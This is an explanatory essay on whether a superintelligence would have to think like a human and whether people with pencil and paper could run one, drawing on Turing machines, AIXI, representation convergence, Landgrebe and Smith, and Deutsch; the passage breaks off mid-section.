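# Must a superintelligence think like a human, and could a group of people simulate one?

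## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People often confuse two questions about such systems. The first is whether a superintelligence would have to think as people do. The second is whether people, alone or in organised groups, could carry out its computation with pencil and paper, and what would follow if they could.

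Whether a superintelligence would think like a human does not settle whether people could simulate it, or vice versa. A chess program can pick moves by working through millions of positions and scoring each with a formula. No player thinks like that, yet people could run the program by hand, because every step is arithmetic a schoolchild could do. On the other hand, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human intelligence arises from a system too complex for anyone to model mathematically. If they are right, a machine that thought exactly as people do might be impossible to run by hand, because nobody could write down its rules.

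"More capable" can also mean several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A person sped up tenfold, for example, would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on work that splits into parallel parts. Ten people looking for the same fact would finish only a little sooner than one. Companies and academic fields are mild versions that already exist. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, but it is not necessarily faster at other work. Bostrom compares this advantage to the one people have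 over other animals, such as chimpanzees, which would not learn algebra even with extra time.

Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, but they differ a good deal on the two questions. A speed superintelligence might think exactly as people do, and running it by hand would remove its only advantage. It is much less clear what a person would gain or lose by working through the steps of a quality superintelligence.

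### Turing's human computer

The theory of computing machines began as a theory of people who calculated by hand. In the 1930s "computer" was a job title, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, many thousands of people did this work in business, government and research. They followed written rules, with no discretion. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know what such a worker could and could not calculate because he was working on David Hilbert's problem of whether there is a method for deciding if any given formula of logic is provable. To show that no such method exists, Turing first had to define what a method is.

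Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, analysed how a human worker calculates on paper. The paper is divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and Turing argued that a single strip of squares would do as well as a page. The stock of symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The worker can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. What the worker does next depends on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind", of which there are finitely many. In one step the worker changes at most one symbol, or looks at a square not too far away. Anything more complicated can be broken down into these steps.

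A Turing machine replaces the states of mind with numbered settings, also called states. It is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols one at a time by following a finite table of rules. For a given state and the symbol being read, a rule determines which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state it enters next.

Turing had a second version of the argument that doesn't use "state of mind", a term that might seem to bring in something only minds have. Suppose the worker does only one step per sitting, then goes away and forgets all about it. He has to leave a note that tells him how to do the next step and write the note after that. The strip and the note together then fix the whole state of the calculation. Turing had one man in mind, but a series of strangers could do the job with the same notes.

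### Adding one without knowing it

A complete example has three rules. The strip holds a row of 1s and 0s, and the worker begins at the right end, in the starting state.

| Symbol in the square | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move one square left and stay in the starting state |
| 0 | 1 | stop |
| blank | 1 | stop |

Suppose the strip reads 1011. The last digit is a 1, so the worker changes it to 0 and moves left. The next digit is also a 1, so the worker does the same again. The third digit from the right is a 0, so the worker changes it to 1 and stops, leaving 1100. In binary notation, where the places count ones, twos, fours and eights, 1011 is eleven and 1100 is twelve, so the worker has added one. The same rules work on a row of any length. On 111, which is seven, the worker changes every 1 to 0, reaches the blank past the left end and writes a 1 there, leaving 1000, which is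 eight. The worker can do this correctly by following the rules, without having heard of binary numbers.

The marks on the strip also have no meaning of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses a notation in its examples where a block of *n* + 1 ones stands for the number *n*, so 1111 means three, whereas in binary it means fifteen. The people who use the result decide which reading applies.

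Three words have fixed meanings from here on, and the little table can illustrate each. To *simulate* a system is to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever steps. To *emulate* it is to reproduce its inner steps as well. A second worker with a printed list of answers, who looks up 1011 and copies out 1100, simulates the first worker without emulating him. To *understand* a process is to grasp why it gives its results well enough to explain, adapt and judge them. Someone who understands the three rules sees that they describe carrying, and could rewrite them for decimal numbers: a 9 becomes 0 and you move on; any other digit goes up by one and you stop. The rote worker could not do that, and would not notice a misprint in the table. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese purely by rule, concerns whether following enough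 rules could ever amount to understanding.

Whether a process emulates another or only simulates it depends on how closely one looks. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, give the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all switch on or off at the same instant according to their neighbours. A Turing machine changes one square at a time, so it can simulate the game but cannot duplicate it. A lone worker who fills in a fresh sheet for each round would likewise get every finished grid right without switching the cells simultaneously. A crowd with one person per cell would come closer to duplicating the game. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, use the two verbs differently, without reference to inner steps. For them, emulating people means matching or exceeding their abilities, and simulating people means imitating them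 with limited success.

### One machine for every table

Each table of rules defines a separate machine, but a table is also a finite list of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a code that turns any table into a string of letters and then into a single whole number. His four-line machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever becomes a 47-digit number. He then designed one machine that, given any such description on its tape, produces the same sequence as the machine described.

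A universal machine emulates another Turing machine, its target, step by step. It writes out the target's complete situation: what is on its tape, which square it is scanning, and what state it is in. It then searches the target's description for the rule that fits that situation, applies it, writes out the new situation, and repeats. The ability to imitate any Turing machine, given its rules and enough time and memory, is called universality. Turing's construction proves that a machine can have this ability, and the result is undisputed.

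For a person at a desk, following the universal machine's own table amounts to repeatedly finding the rule that fits, carrying it out, and writing down how far they have got. Turing wrote in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber (an eraser) who keeps to strict discipline "is in effect a universal machine", a remark that Maguire and colleagues quote.

Even a universal machine cannot compute everything. The 1936 paper also proves that no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. This limit applies equally to the worker and to a superintelligence that is itself a program, so it gives neither an advantage.

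### The Church-Turing thesis and the claim about physics

The universality theorem is about Turing machines. The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following fixed rules. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent claim by a different route at about the same time as Turing. "Following fixed rules" has a technical sense here. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy account, the instructions must be exact, finite in number, and give the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to carry them out with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity.

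The evidence for the thesis is strong. Nobody has found a convincing counterexample. Four definitions of computability from 1936, by Turing, Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post, look quite different but pick out exactly the same functions. Turing's analysis of the worker at the desk also supports the thesis. Turing did not regard any of this as proof. He called the possible arguments "appeals to intuition", and in 1954 he placed a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". Saul Kripke and others have since argued that the thesis is provable. The encyclopedia's answer seems right: the thesis can be proved to follow from Turing's description of the worker, but nobody has proved that the description is correct.

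That dispute matters less here because running a machine by hand requires the converse, that a person can do whatever a Turing machine does. This is easier to establish, since a table of rules is already a set of instructions that someone can follow without insight.

The name "Church-Turing thesis" is often also used for a much stronger claim. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed physical versions of the thesis. As Copeland and Shagrir state it, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. This would include brains, storms and machines of any design, even if nothing in them resembles following a rule. The claim does not follow from Turing's theorem or from the original Church-Turing thesis, though good philosophers have written as if it did. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy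 entry quotes Daniel Dennett crediting Turing with a proof that his universal machine can compute whatever any computer of any architecture can, but Turing proved this only for Turing machines.

Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of the physical claim by strength. The modest version is that physical computing devices can compute only what Turing machines can. The bold version extends this to all physical processes, and the "super-bold" version adds that Turing machines can answer every question about how a physical system will behave. Theorists have described systems that would violate these claims. In one design, by István Németi and colleagues, an ordinary computer stays on Earth while an observer flies into a slowly rotating black hole. Time on Earth speeds up without limit relative to the observer, so the observer could learn the outcome of an endless computation in about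 an hour. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that even the strongest version is false in the actual universe, but they think it is far too early to call it true.

### The Turing-machine argument

These ideas combine into a short argument that people could run a superintelligence:

1. A superintelligence is a computation.
2. A universal machine can run any computation.
3. A person with enough paper and time is a universal machine.
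4. So people could, in principle, run a superintelligence.

Premise 1 is an assumption about what kind of thing a superintelligence would be. If it is a program on a digital computer, as today's AI systems are, the premise holds because the processor's basic operations are copying, comparing and doing arithmetic on finite strings of digits, all of which a person can do on paper. The worker can make random choices by tossing a coin. Turing's paper includes "choice machines", which wait at certain points for an outside operator to decide. If the superintelligence were some other sort of physical system, such as an analogue device or a grown brain, the premise would depend on the physical claim, which is an open conjecture.

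Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a superintelligence will ever exist. They argue that we cannot get the equations or the starting conditions needed to simulate a brain, which would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy with. They accept that the brain is wholly physical, and they do not say that its workings would be uncomputable if we knew them. They also argue that a system trained on past data is not guaranteed to cope when the world changes. The first argument counts against copying a brain particle by particle. It counts much less against a machine that becomes capable in some other way, and that possibility raises again the question of whether a superintelligence must think like a human. The second argument applies to people too, since they also learn from the past without a guarantee.

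Premise 2 is a theorem if "computation" means something that a Turing machine does. If the word covers every procedure that anyone might call a computation, the premise becomes a thesis. Turing's argument doesn't support this broader version, because it relies on the limits of a human worker, and a parallel machine can change any number of symbols at once. A Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, but perhaps far more slowly. For example, Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring numbers is much faster than any known method for an ordinary computer. This difference in speed affects how long the worker needs, but not whether the premise is true.

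Premise 3 is an idealisation. Like the Church-Turing thesis, it ignores boredom, death and running out of paper. A relay of workers could continue after any one of them died, but they could still run out of paper. According to the encyclopedia's *Turing Machines* entry, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The premise also ignores how long people would take to simulate an actual AI system, which can be estimated by counting operations.

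Some researchers claim much more for people than the ability to do rote work. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) argue in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that human thought probably cannot gain more expressive power in theory, though limited resources constrain it severely in practice. Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that can be created. Premise 3 requires only a worker who can follow the table, so "run" in the conclusion means emulate. To conclude that people could also understand a superintelligence would require an additional premise like Deutsch's.

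## Whether a superintelligence has to think like a human: the arguments on each side

The case that a superintelligence need not think like a human starts from the fact that very different procedures can give the same answers. The usual school method for 23 × 14 splits 14 into 10 and 4, multiplies 23 by each, and adds 230 and 92 to get 322. An older method needs only halving, doubling and adding. It starts with the two numbers side by side, then repeatedly halves the left one, ignoring remainders, and doubles the right one.

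| Halve | Double | Left number odd? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 14 | yes |
| 11 | 28 | yes |
| 5 | 56 | yes |
| 2 | 112 | no |
| 1 | 224 | yes |

The last step is to add up the right-hand numbers in the rows where the left one is odd: 14 + 28 + 56 + 224 = 322. This works because 23 is 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, and the numbers added are 14 times 1, 2, 4 and 16. The two methods give the same answer for every pair of positive whole numbers, but a person using the second one never has to learn a times table beyond two.

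Each method simulates the other without emulating it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2023) treats simulating and emulating as the two ends of a spectrum. He thinks most AI researchers aim only to simulate, because they just want the job done.

Multiplication is an easy case, of course. That arithmetic has several methods does not show that general intelligence has several.

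### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, the British philosopher Aaron Sloman pointed out that minds already differ between adults and infants, between cultures, and between people, chimpanzees, dogs and mice. Machines add more variety, since two identical computers behave differently when they run different programs. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He thought the space of possible systems has many breaks in it and is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He proposed listing what different systems can and can't do, then explaining which mechanisms give them those abilities. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Shanahan (2018) uses the phrase to cover extraterrestrial minds and every kind of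 AI that anyone could build as well.

Sloman called for a survey, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, turned the idea into an argument. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reproduces his map of the space, in which a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the rest of a huge area is minds in general. Humans sit close together because they belong to one sexually reproducing species and so share one brain design. "Artificial intelligence" is a label for nearly everything else. Yudkowsky also argues that there are up to two to the trillionth power minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, so a claim that all of them do some particular thing has up to that many chances to be false. "Every superintelligence thinks like a human" is a claim of this type.

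Yampolskiy argues that if minds are programs, each one corresponds to a whole number, as Turing's tables do. He also argues that there are infinitely many possible minds, because for any mind with a favourite number, you can make another whose favourite number is one higher.

That proof is valid, but it establishes very little, because a mind that differs from yours only in its favourite number still thinks the way you do. Yudkowsky's count has a related weakness. Nearly all strings of a trillion bits are gibberish, and requiring a mind to be far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task rules out most of the rest. The minds that remain could have a great deal in common. The map does shift the burden of proof, so anyone who says that a superintelligence must think like a human has to explain why being that capable would require it.

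Biology gives some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would think like a human. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligent machines, describes the human level of intelligence as an accident of factors such as the speed of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. The brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it does many things at once. If some human ways of thinking are workarounds for slow neurons, a machine with fast parts would not need them. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, adds that evolution never selected brains for algebraic number theory.

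Pinker, a psychologist, doubts that a superintelligence could exist. He sees intelligence as a collection of separate mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, rather than a single quantity that engineers could increase. But even if he is right about the mechanisms, that does little to support the claim that a superintelligence must think like a human, since someone could build one from a different collection of mechanisms.

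### AIXI, an ideal agent with no human psychology

The clearest example of intelligence specified without reference to people is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it works. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is just a number. In a game of chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed lifetime, and at the start it knows nothing about the environment. It picks each action like this:

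1. Consider every program that could be generating the observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, and the list contains every computable one.
2. Throw out the programs that disagree with anything observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Simple hypotheses therefore count for more.
4. For every possible plan, work out how much reward each program would pay, and average these amounts using the weights. A plan can include instructions like "if that fails, go back to the other button".
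5. Take the first action of the plan with the highest average, see what happens, and start again.

A toy example with two buttons and three programs shows the steps. The program lengths are invented, and the real calculation covers infinitely many programs.

| Program | Length | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 bits | 0 | 1 |

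The agent presses left and receives 1, which eliminates C. A has a weight of 1/8 and B has 1/16, so the agent gives A a probability of two thirds and B one third. If it has only one press remaining, it should press left again for a certain 1, because the right button gives only two thirds on average. If it has three presses remaining, pressing left every time gives a total of 3. If it tries the right button first, there is a one-in-three chance that it receives 2, keeps pressing right and ends up with 6. Otherwise it receives nothing, presses left twice and ends up with 2. The average is 10/3, or about 3.3, so the agent explores by trying the right button because that raises its expected total, without anyone having built in curiosity.

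*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. No agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, though a specialist may do better in a particular environment. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed that average as a universal measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.

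Nothing in the five steps refers to people. AIXI starts without language, vision, emotions or the idea of a physical object. It doesn't have logic built in either. Hutter expects it to learn logical reasoning if that helps it collect reward, but says that nobody has yet shown this. So we can define the best behaviour in an unknown world without referring to human psychology. But the definition doesn't exclude human-like ideas. If the shortest program that fits the observations describes a world of solid objects, AIXI will predict and act as if solid objects exist.

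No computer can run AIXI, so its definition can't serve as a design for a machine. Running it exactly would require knowing what every program will output, but some programs run forever without giving a result, and no general method can identify them all. At best, a computer could produce guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually stop changing, with no way to tell when they have. A person with pencil and paper faces the same limit, so the Turing-machine argument for running a superintelligence by hand doesn't apply to AIXI. Researchers have built rough approximations, one of which learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains.

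A subtler problem is that AIXI's behavior can also depend on the language in which programs are written, or more exactly on which universal machine runs them. When the task is only to predict a sequence, switching machines changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable way of behaving, such as always sitting still, they construct a universal machine that gives heavy weight to a world where everything is normal while the agent sits still, but the reward is zero forever once it moves. AIXI will then keep sitting still as long as it expects more than a tiny reward for doing so. Because it never moves, it never finds out that moving would not have ended its rewards.

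Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter measure is "entirely subjective", because AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable policy close to the maximum, depending on the choice of universal Turing machine. Extra exploration partly solves this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts on it for a while. Even so, an ideal agent needs starting assumptions, though not human psychology, and it does well only if those assumptions suit the world it is in. Evolution supplied people with theirs, and a machine needs a source for its own.

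AIXI also has unlimited time to think, which no real machine has. As Yampolskiy notes, minds with limited resources have to settle for simplifications that are good enough. Perhaps any simplifications that work well in this world look rather like the ones humans use.

### One world, the same abstractions

This is the first of three separate arguments that a superintelligence would think like a human. (Deutsch makes a further claim, that any true AI would be a person.) Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek that shows the argument's appeal. Someone flying a hot-air balloon could in principle describe the gas inside atom by atom. That description would contain far more information than the gas's temperature and pressure, but nearly all of it would be useless for flying. Temperature and pressure are useful concepts because of how gases behave, regardless of who is flying,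 so a Martian balloonist would probably arrive at them too.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) makes a general claim of this kind about neural networks. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The paper hypothesizes that as networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from images and another from text. It proposes that this happens because images and texts are both projections of a single underlying reality, so networks that model either one well end up with the same statistical model of that reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things.

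Philosophers have also criticized the reasoning behind this, apart from the question of how well measurements on real models support it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, on which models converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data, from a bolder one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. It warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious, because a larger space of possible correlations offers more chance matches. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations line up but finds the Platonic explanation unmotivated, partly because it's unclear what it would mean for a network to know the underlying reality.

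The modest reading is enough for an argument about likeness, but it leaves two gaps. First, networks mostly learn from photographs and texts that people chose to produce, so if the networks agree with one another and with us, the cause could be those human choices rather than the world itself. Second, if capable minds do converge on the best description of the world as they improve, a superintelligence should be further along than we are. It would share our good concepts, such as temperature, and drop the others, just as better-informed chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that a physicist in 1700 might have used to explain burning.

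### Narrow channels and human concepts

Genewein and colleagues summarise an argument that counts against convergence, from the 2024 work of Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher. People can think much faster than they can communicate, so they have a very high "embodiment factor", Lawrence's term for the ratio between a system's internal processing and its rate of input and output. A person describing a day's experience has to compress it into a few minutes of talk, and the listener needs a rich model of the world and of the speaker to fill in the rest. On this account, the narrow channel forces people to form deep internal models and layers of abstraction.

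Machines have a low embodiment factor, meaning that they can communicate quickly relative to how fast they compute. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and a program can pass on everything it has learned by copying its memory exactly. A person has to say "she looks like her mother", but a machine could send images of both faces. Lawrence concludes that machines may never need abstractions as coarse as ours, and so may not acquire the ability to form them, or may form finer and quite different ones.

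The argument seems right about one source of human concepts, but limited memory also makes compression useful, as does the need to predict things one hasn't seen. Even AIXI, which has unlimited memory and processing power, gives more weight to shorter programs. A machine with a wide communication channel would therefore still have reason to look for regularities, though it might lack concepts that are mainly useful in conversation, where a rough but familiar word works better than an exact but unknown one.

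Genewein and colleagues raise a different reservation, that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree. They leave open whether this is enough to overcome the problem. Their remark suggests a second argument that a superintelligence would think like a human, one that doesn't depend on what the world is like. A system that learns to predict human writing acquires our concepts without having had our narrow channel, because it has to track the distinctions people draw, including those that exist only because people care about them, such as the difference between a gift and a bribe.

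This is a plausible account of today's language models, but it does not show that a superintelligence must have human concepts, because that depends on how developers choose to train it. The small AIXI approximation learned Pacman without reading anything about it. The human contribution to training may also shrink as systems improve. Genewein and colleagues expect that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably require getting past the limits of human-made data, for instance by letting systems learn from simulations and their own experience. Such training might preserve the concepts a system inherited from human writing or replace them with ones that work better. A system could also keep our concepts only for talking to us, much as a chemist can discuss phlogiston with a historian without believing in it.

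### Landgrebe and Smith: human intelligence or none

Landgrebe and Smith make the most demanding claim about how closely a superintelligence must resemble a human. In a premise that Rapaport quotes and attacks, their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* states that the "only way" to engineer intelligence comparable to a human's is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, which is roughly the brain and whatever else in the body takes part in thinking. They also argue that nobody will ever have the equations to copy a brain, and that no computer can emulate this system. On their view, a superintelligence would have to work as people do, so there will never be one.

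Their October 2026 paper bases its mathematical argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take a simple non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which a coin toss each round multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round, so almost everyone eventually goes broke.

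Landgrebe and Smith think that living things and their surroundings are non-ergodic in a far less tractable way than this gamble, with no stable pattern to sample. They therefore doubt systems trained on past data, arguing that in an open environment the new data never come from the same distribution as the old. People can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this ability.

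They have three replies to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only fixed functions on bounded domains. And it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate, which they deny. The first two replies are correct as mathematics, but the third depends on whether their account of intelligence is right.

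The 2026 paper claims that intelligent behaviour requires the working of the whole system, though it doesn't restate the "only way" premise. Its evidence is that brain disease and intoxication impair thinking even when only part of the system goes wrong. This shows that a human brain needs its parts in order, but not what a different kind of system needs. A bird with damaged feathers flies badly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making the same comparison: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport also describes someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough. The second claim is true, but the first is false because rockets can reach the moon.

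Rapaport also asks whose brain the emulation would have to copy, since there is no generic one. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only need to fall within it. It might not need a perfect model of anything to do so. People misunderstand puns and sometimes freeze in emergencies, and they cope with a world too complicated for them by ignoring most of it.

Landgrebe and Smith insist that the brain is wholly physical, so by their own account a physical thing can cope with non-ergodic surroundings without a complete mathematical model of them. They reply that a computer can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement models, and that adequate models of complex systems are impossible. Rapaport thinks they have slipped into using "adequate" to mean "perfect". He also finds that they draw conclusions about what no mathematics could ever do from what present mathematics can't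 do. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof that modelling complex systems is impossible, whereas there is such a proof for the halting problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether a program will ever stop.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Recent results in mathematics count against this. Genewein and colleagues list several that AI systems have produced, including a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Nobody had found these proofs before, so they were not in any training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, with strict rules, and that the real test is an unscripted conversation or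 a changing society. That is a fair reply, but it concedes that machines can do a good deal of intellectual work without emulating a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful about test scores than their title suggests. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models score lower than they should. The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the answers, which inflates their scores. Landgrebe and Smith say such audits weaken the evidence for general machine intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible.

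The "only way" premise doesn't support the idea that superintelligent machines will exist and think like humans. If it were true, there would be no superintelligence to compare with people, and if it is false, it gives no reason to expect one to resemble us.

### Four senses of thinking alike

People who disagree about whether a superintelligence must think like a human often mean different things by "like". They might mean that it has the same outputs, makes the same errors, uses the same concepts or goes through the same steps. Two systems can be alike in one of these ways but not another, just as the two ways of multiplying 23 by 14 give the same answer through different steps.

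The two methods have the same outputs. Yampolskiy defines mutual understanding in these terms, so that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs. That is much weaker than understanding as this report uses the word, since two pupils can both write 322 without being able to follow each other's working. A superintelligence can't match people's outputs on every task, or it would be no more capable than they are, but it could match them wherever they get things right, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic.

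A teacher who sees only correct answers cannot tell which method a pupil used, but one wrong answer may be enough. Suppose two pupils multiply 23 by 14, which is 322. One uses the school method but forgets to carry when multiplying 23 by 4, and gets 82 instead of 92 and a total of 312. The other repeatedly halves 23 and doubles 14 but overlooks the second row, and gets 294. If human mistakes come partly from slow neurons and small memories, a machine without those limits should make different ones.

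Two thinkers share concepts when they divide up a subject in the same way. The school method and the other method differ in this respect, because the first is built on tens and the second on twos. The convergence argument and the argument from human writing are both about shared concepts. The case for likeness is most persuasive here, at least for concepts such as temperature that are useful to anyone dealing with what they describe. Neither argument implies that a machine would use a concept the way a human does. For example, two chess players may both know what a pin is, but one spots it at a glance and the other finds it by checking every move.

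Emulating a human mind means going through the same steps it does. Of the three arguments, only Landgrebe and Smith's requires a superintelligence to do this, though one still could. A faithful copy of a human brain, if anyone could make one, would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence when run on fast enough hardware. It would also resemble people in the other senses, at least on any task that a person had time to finish.

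The opposite inference, from shared errors to shared steps, is riskier. Shared errors are usually good evidence of shared steps, but two pupils can also give the same wrong answer because they copied it from the same sheet. Similarly, a machine that learned from human writing might repeat a common human mistake because it had read it many times, even if it worked nothing like we do.

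## The view that people could follow anything a superintelligence does

People might be able to follow everything a machine does even if it thinks quite differently from them. For example, someone who learned the school method of multiplication can learn to multiply by halving and doubling in a few minutes. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, believes that people could come to understand anything that any other mind understands.

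He made the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's answer goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some other intelligence understands a thing that people can't.
2. Either human brains are too slow or hold too little, or the obstacle is of some other kind.
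3. If the obstacle is speed or memory, tools can remove it. Pencil and paper have extended human memory for centuries, and computers now add speed.
4. If the obstacle is of any other kind, automation can't help, and part of the world is inexplicable.
5. Believing in an inexplicable part of the world is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone, which put winter down to a goddess's stay in the underworld.
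6. So people can explain anything that has an explanation.

Step 4 is the doubtful one, because something inexplicable to people may still have an explanation. Chimpanzees will never understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Similarly, the aliens Rees has in mind can explain what we can't.

Deutsch objects that claims that some problems are beyond us are arbitrary. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022) what could falsify his view, he said that no experiment could, since it is a philosophical theory. But he thinks that anyone who calls a problem insoluble owes an explanation of why, and that "it may be beyond us" fits every unsolved problem equally well. This is good advice for researchers, who would otherwise have an excuse to give up on any problem. It shows that nobody should assume a limit without an argument, but not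 that there is no limit.

Deutsch also rejects the comparison with animals, because he thinks they explain nothing. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping from a countertop onto the handle. Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes, which copes with new surroundings without creating new explanations. He thinks the ability to explain arrives in a jump rather than by degrees, and compares it to a jump in ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals need new letters for larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number.

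The digits in the number example are universal only for whole numbers. No finite row of them gives exactly one third, so people had to invent fractions. Likewise, if human thought did make a jump to universality, it might be universal only within a limited domain.

### Would every AI be a person?

In the same book, Deutsch guesses that every AI would be a person, by which he means a general-purpose explainer like us. He allows that there could be levels in between, but tentatively assumes there are none. His further reasoning in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and then criticise them. Deutsch infers that anything that thinks, whether biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so ideas like culture, creativity, disobedience and morality apply to it too.

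If he is right, a superintelligence would share some of our steps, but only in a very general sense. For example, two chess players can both guess and criticise without ever considering the same move.

It's also unclear whether his guess covers every superintelligence. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by a Dutch research organisation, he calls AI and artificial general intelligence almost opposites. He says an AI obeys its program, and one that beats the world chess champion can't write a book about how it won because it doesn't know what it did. He also says AI can't create anything new, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems have produced original mathematical proofs. He could reply that a proof need not explain anything. But then a machine could outdo people at much intellectual work without being an explainer, and we could learn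 little about such a machine from his guess.

### Hardware, software and the people who can't read a deposit slip

In the Patel interview, Deutsch divides his argument into hardware and software. The hardware is a brain that can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can lift. He argues that if some minds had a special component, perhaps for love or mathematical insight, it could only be more computing machinery, joined to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. A device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person who lacked the component could have one fitted.

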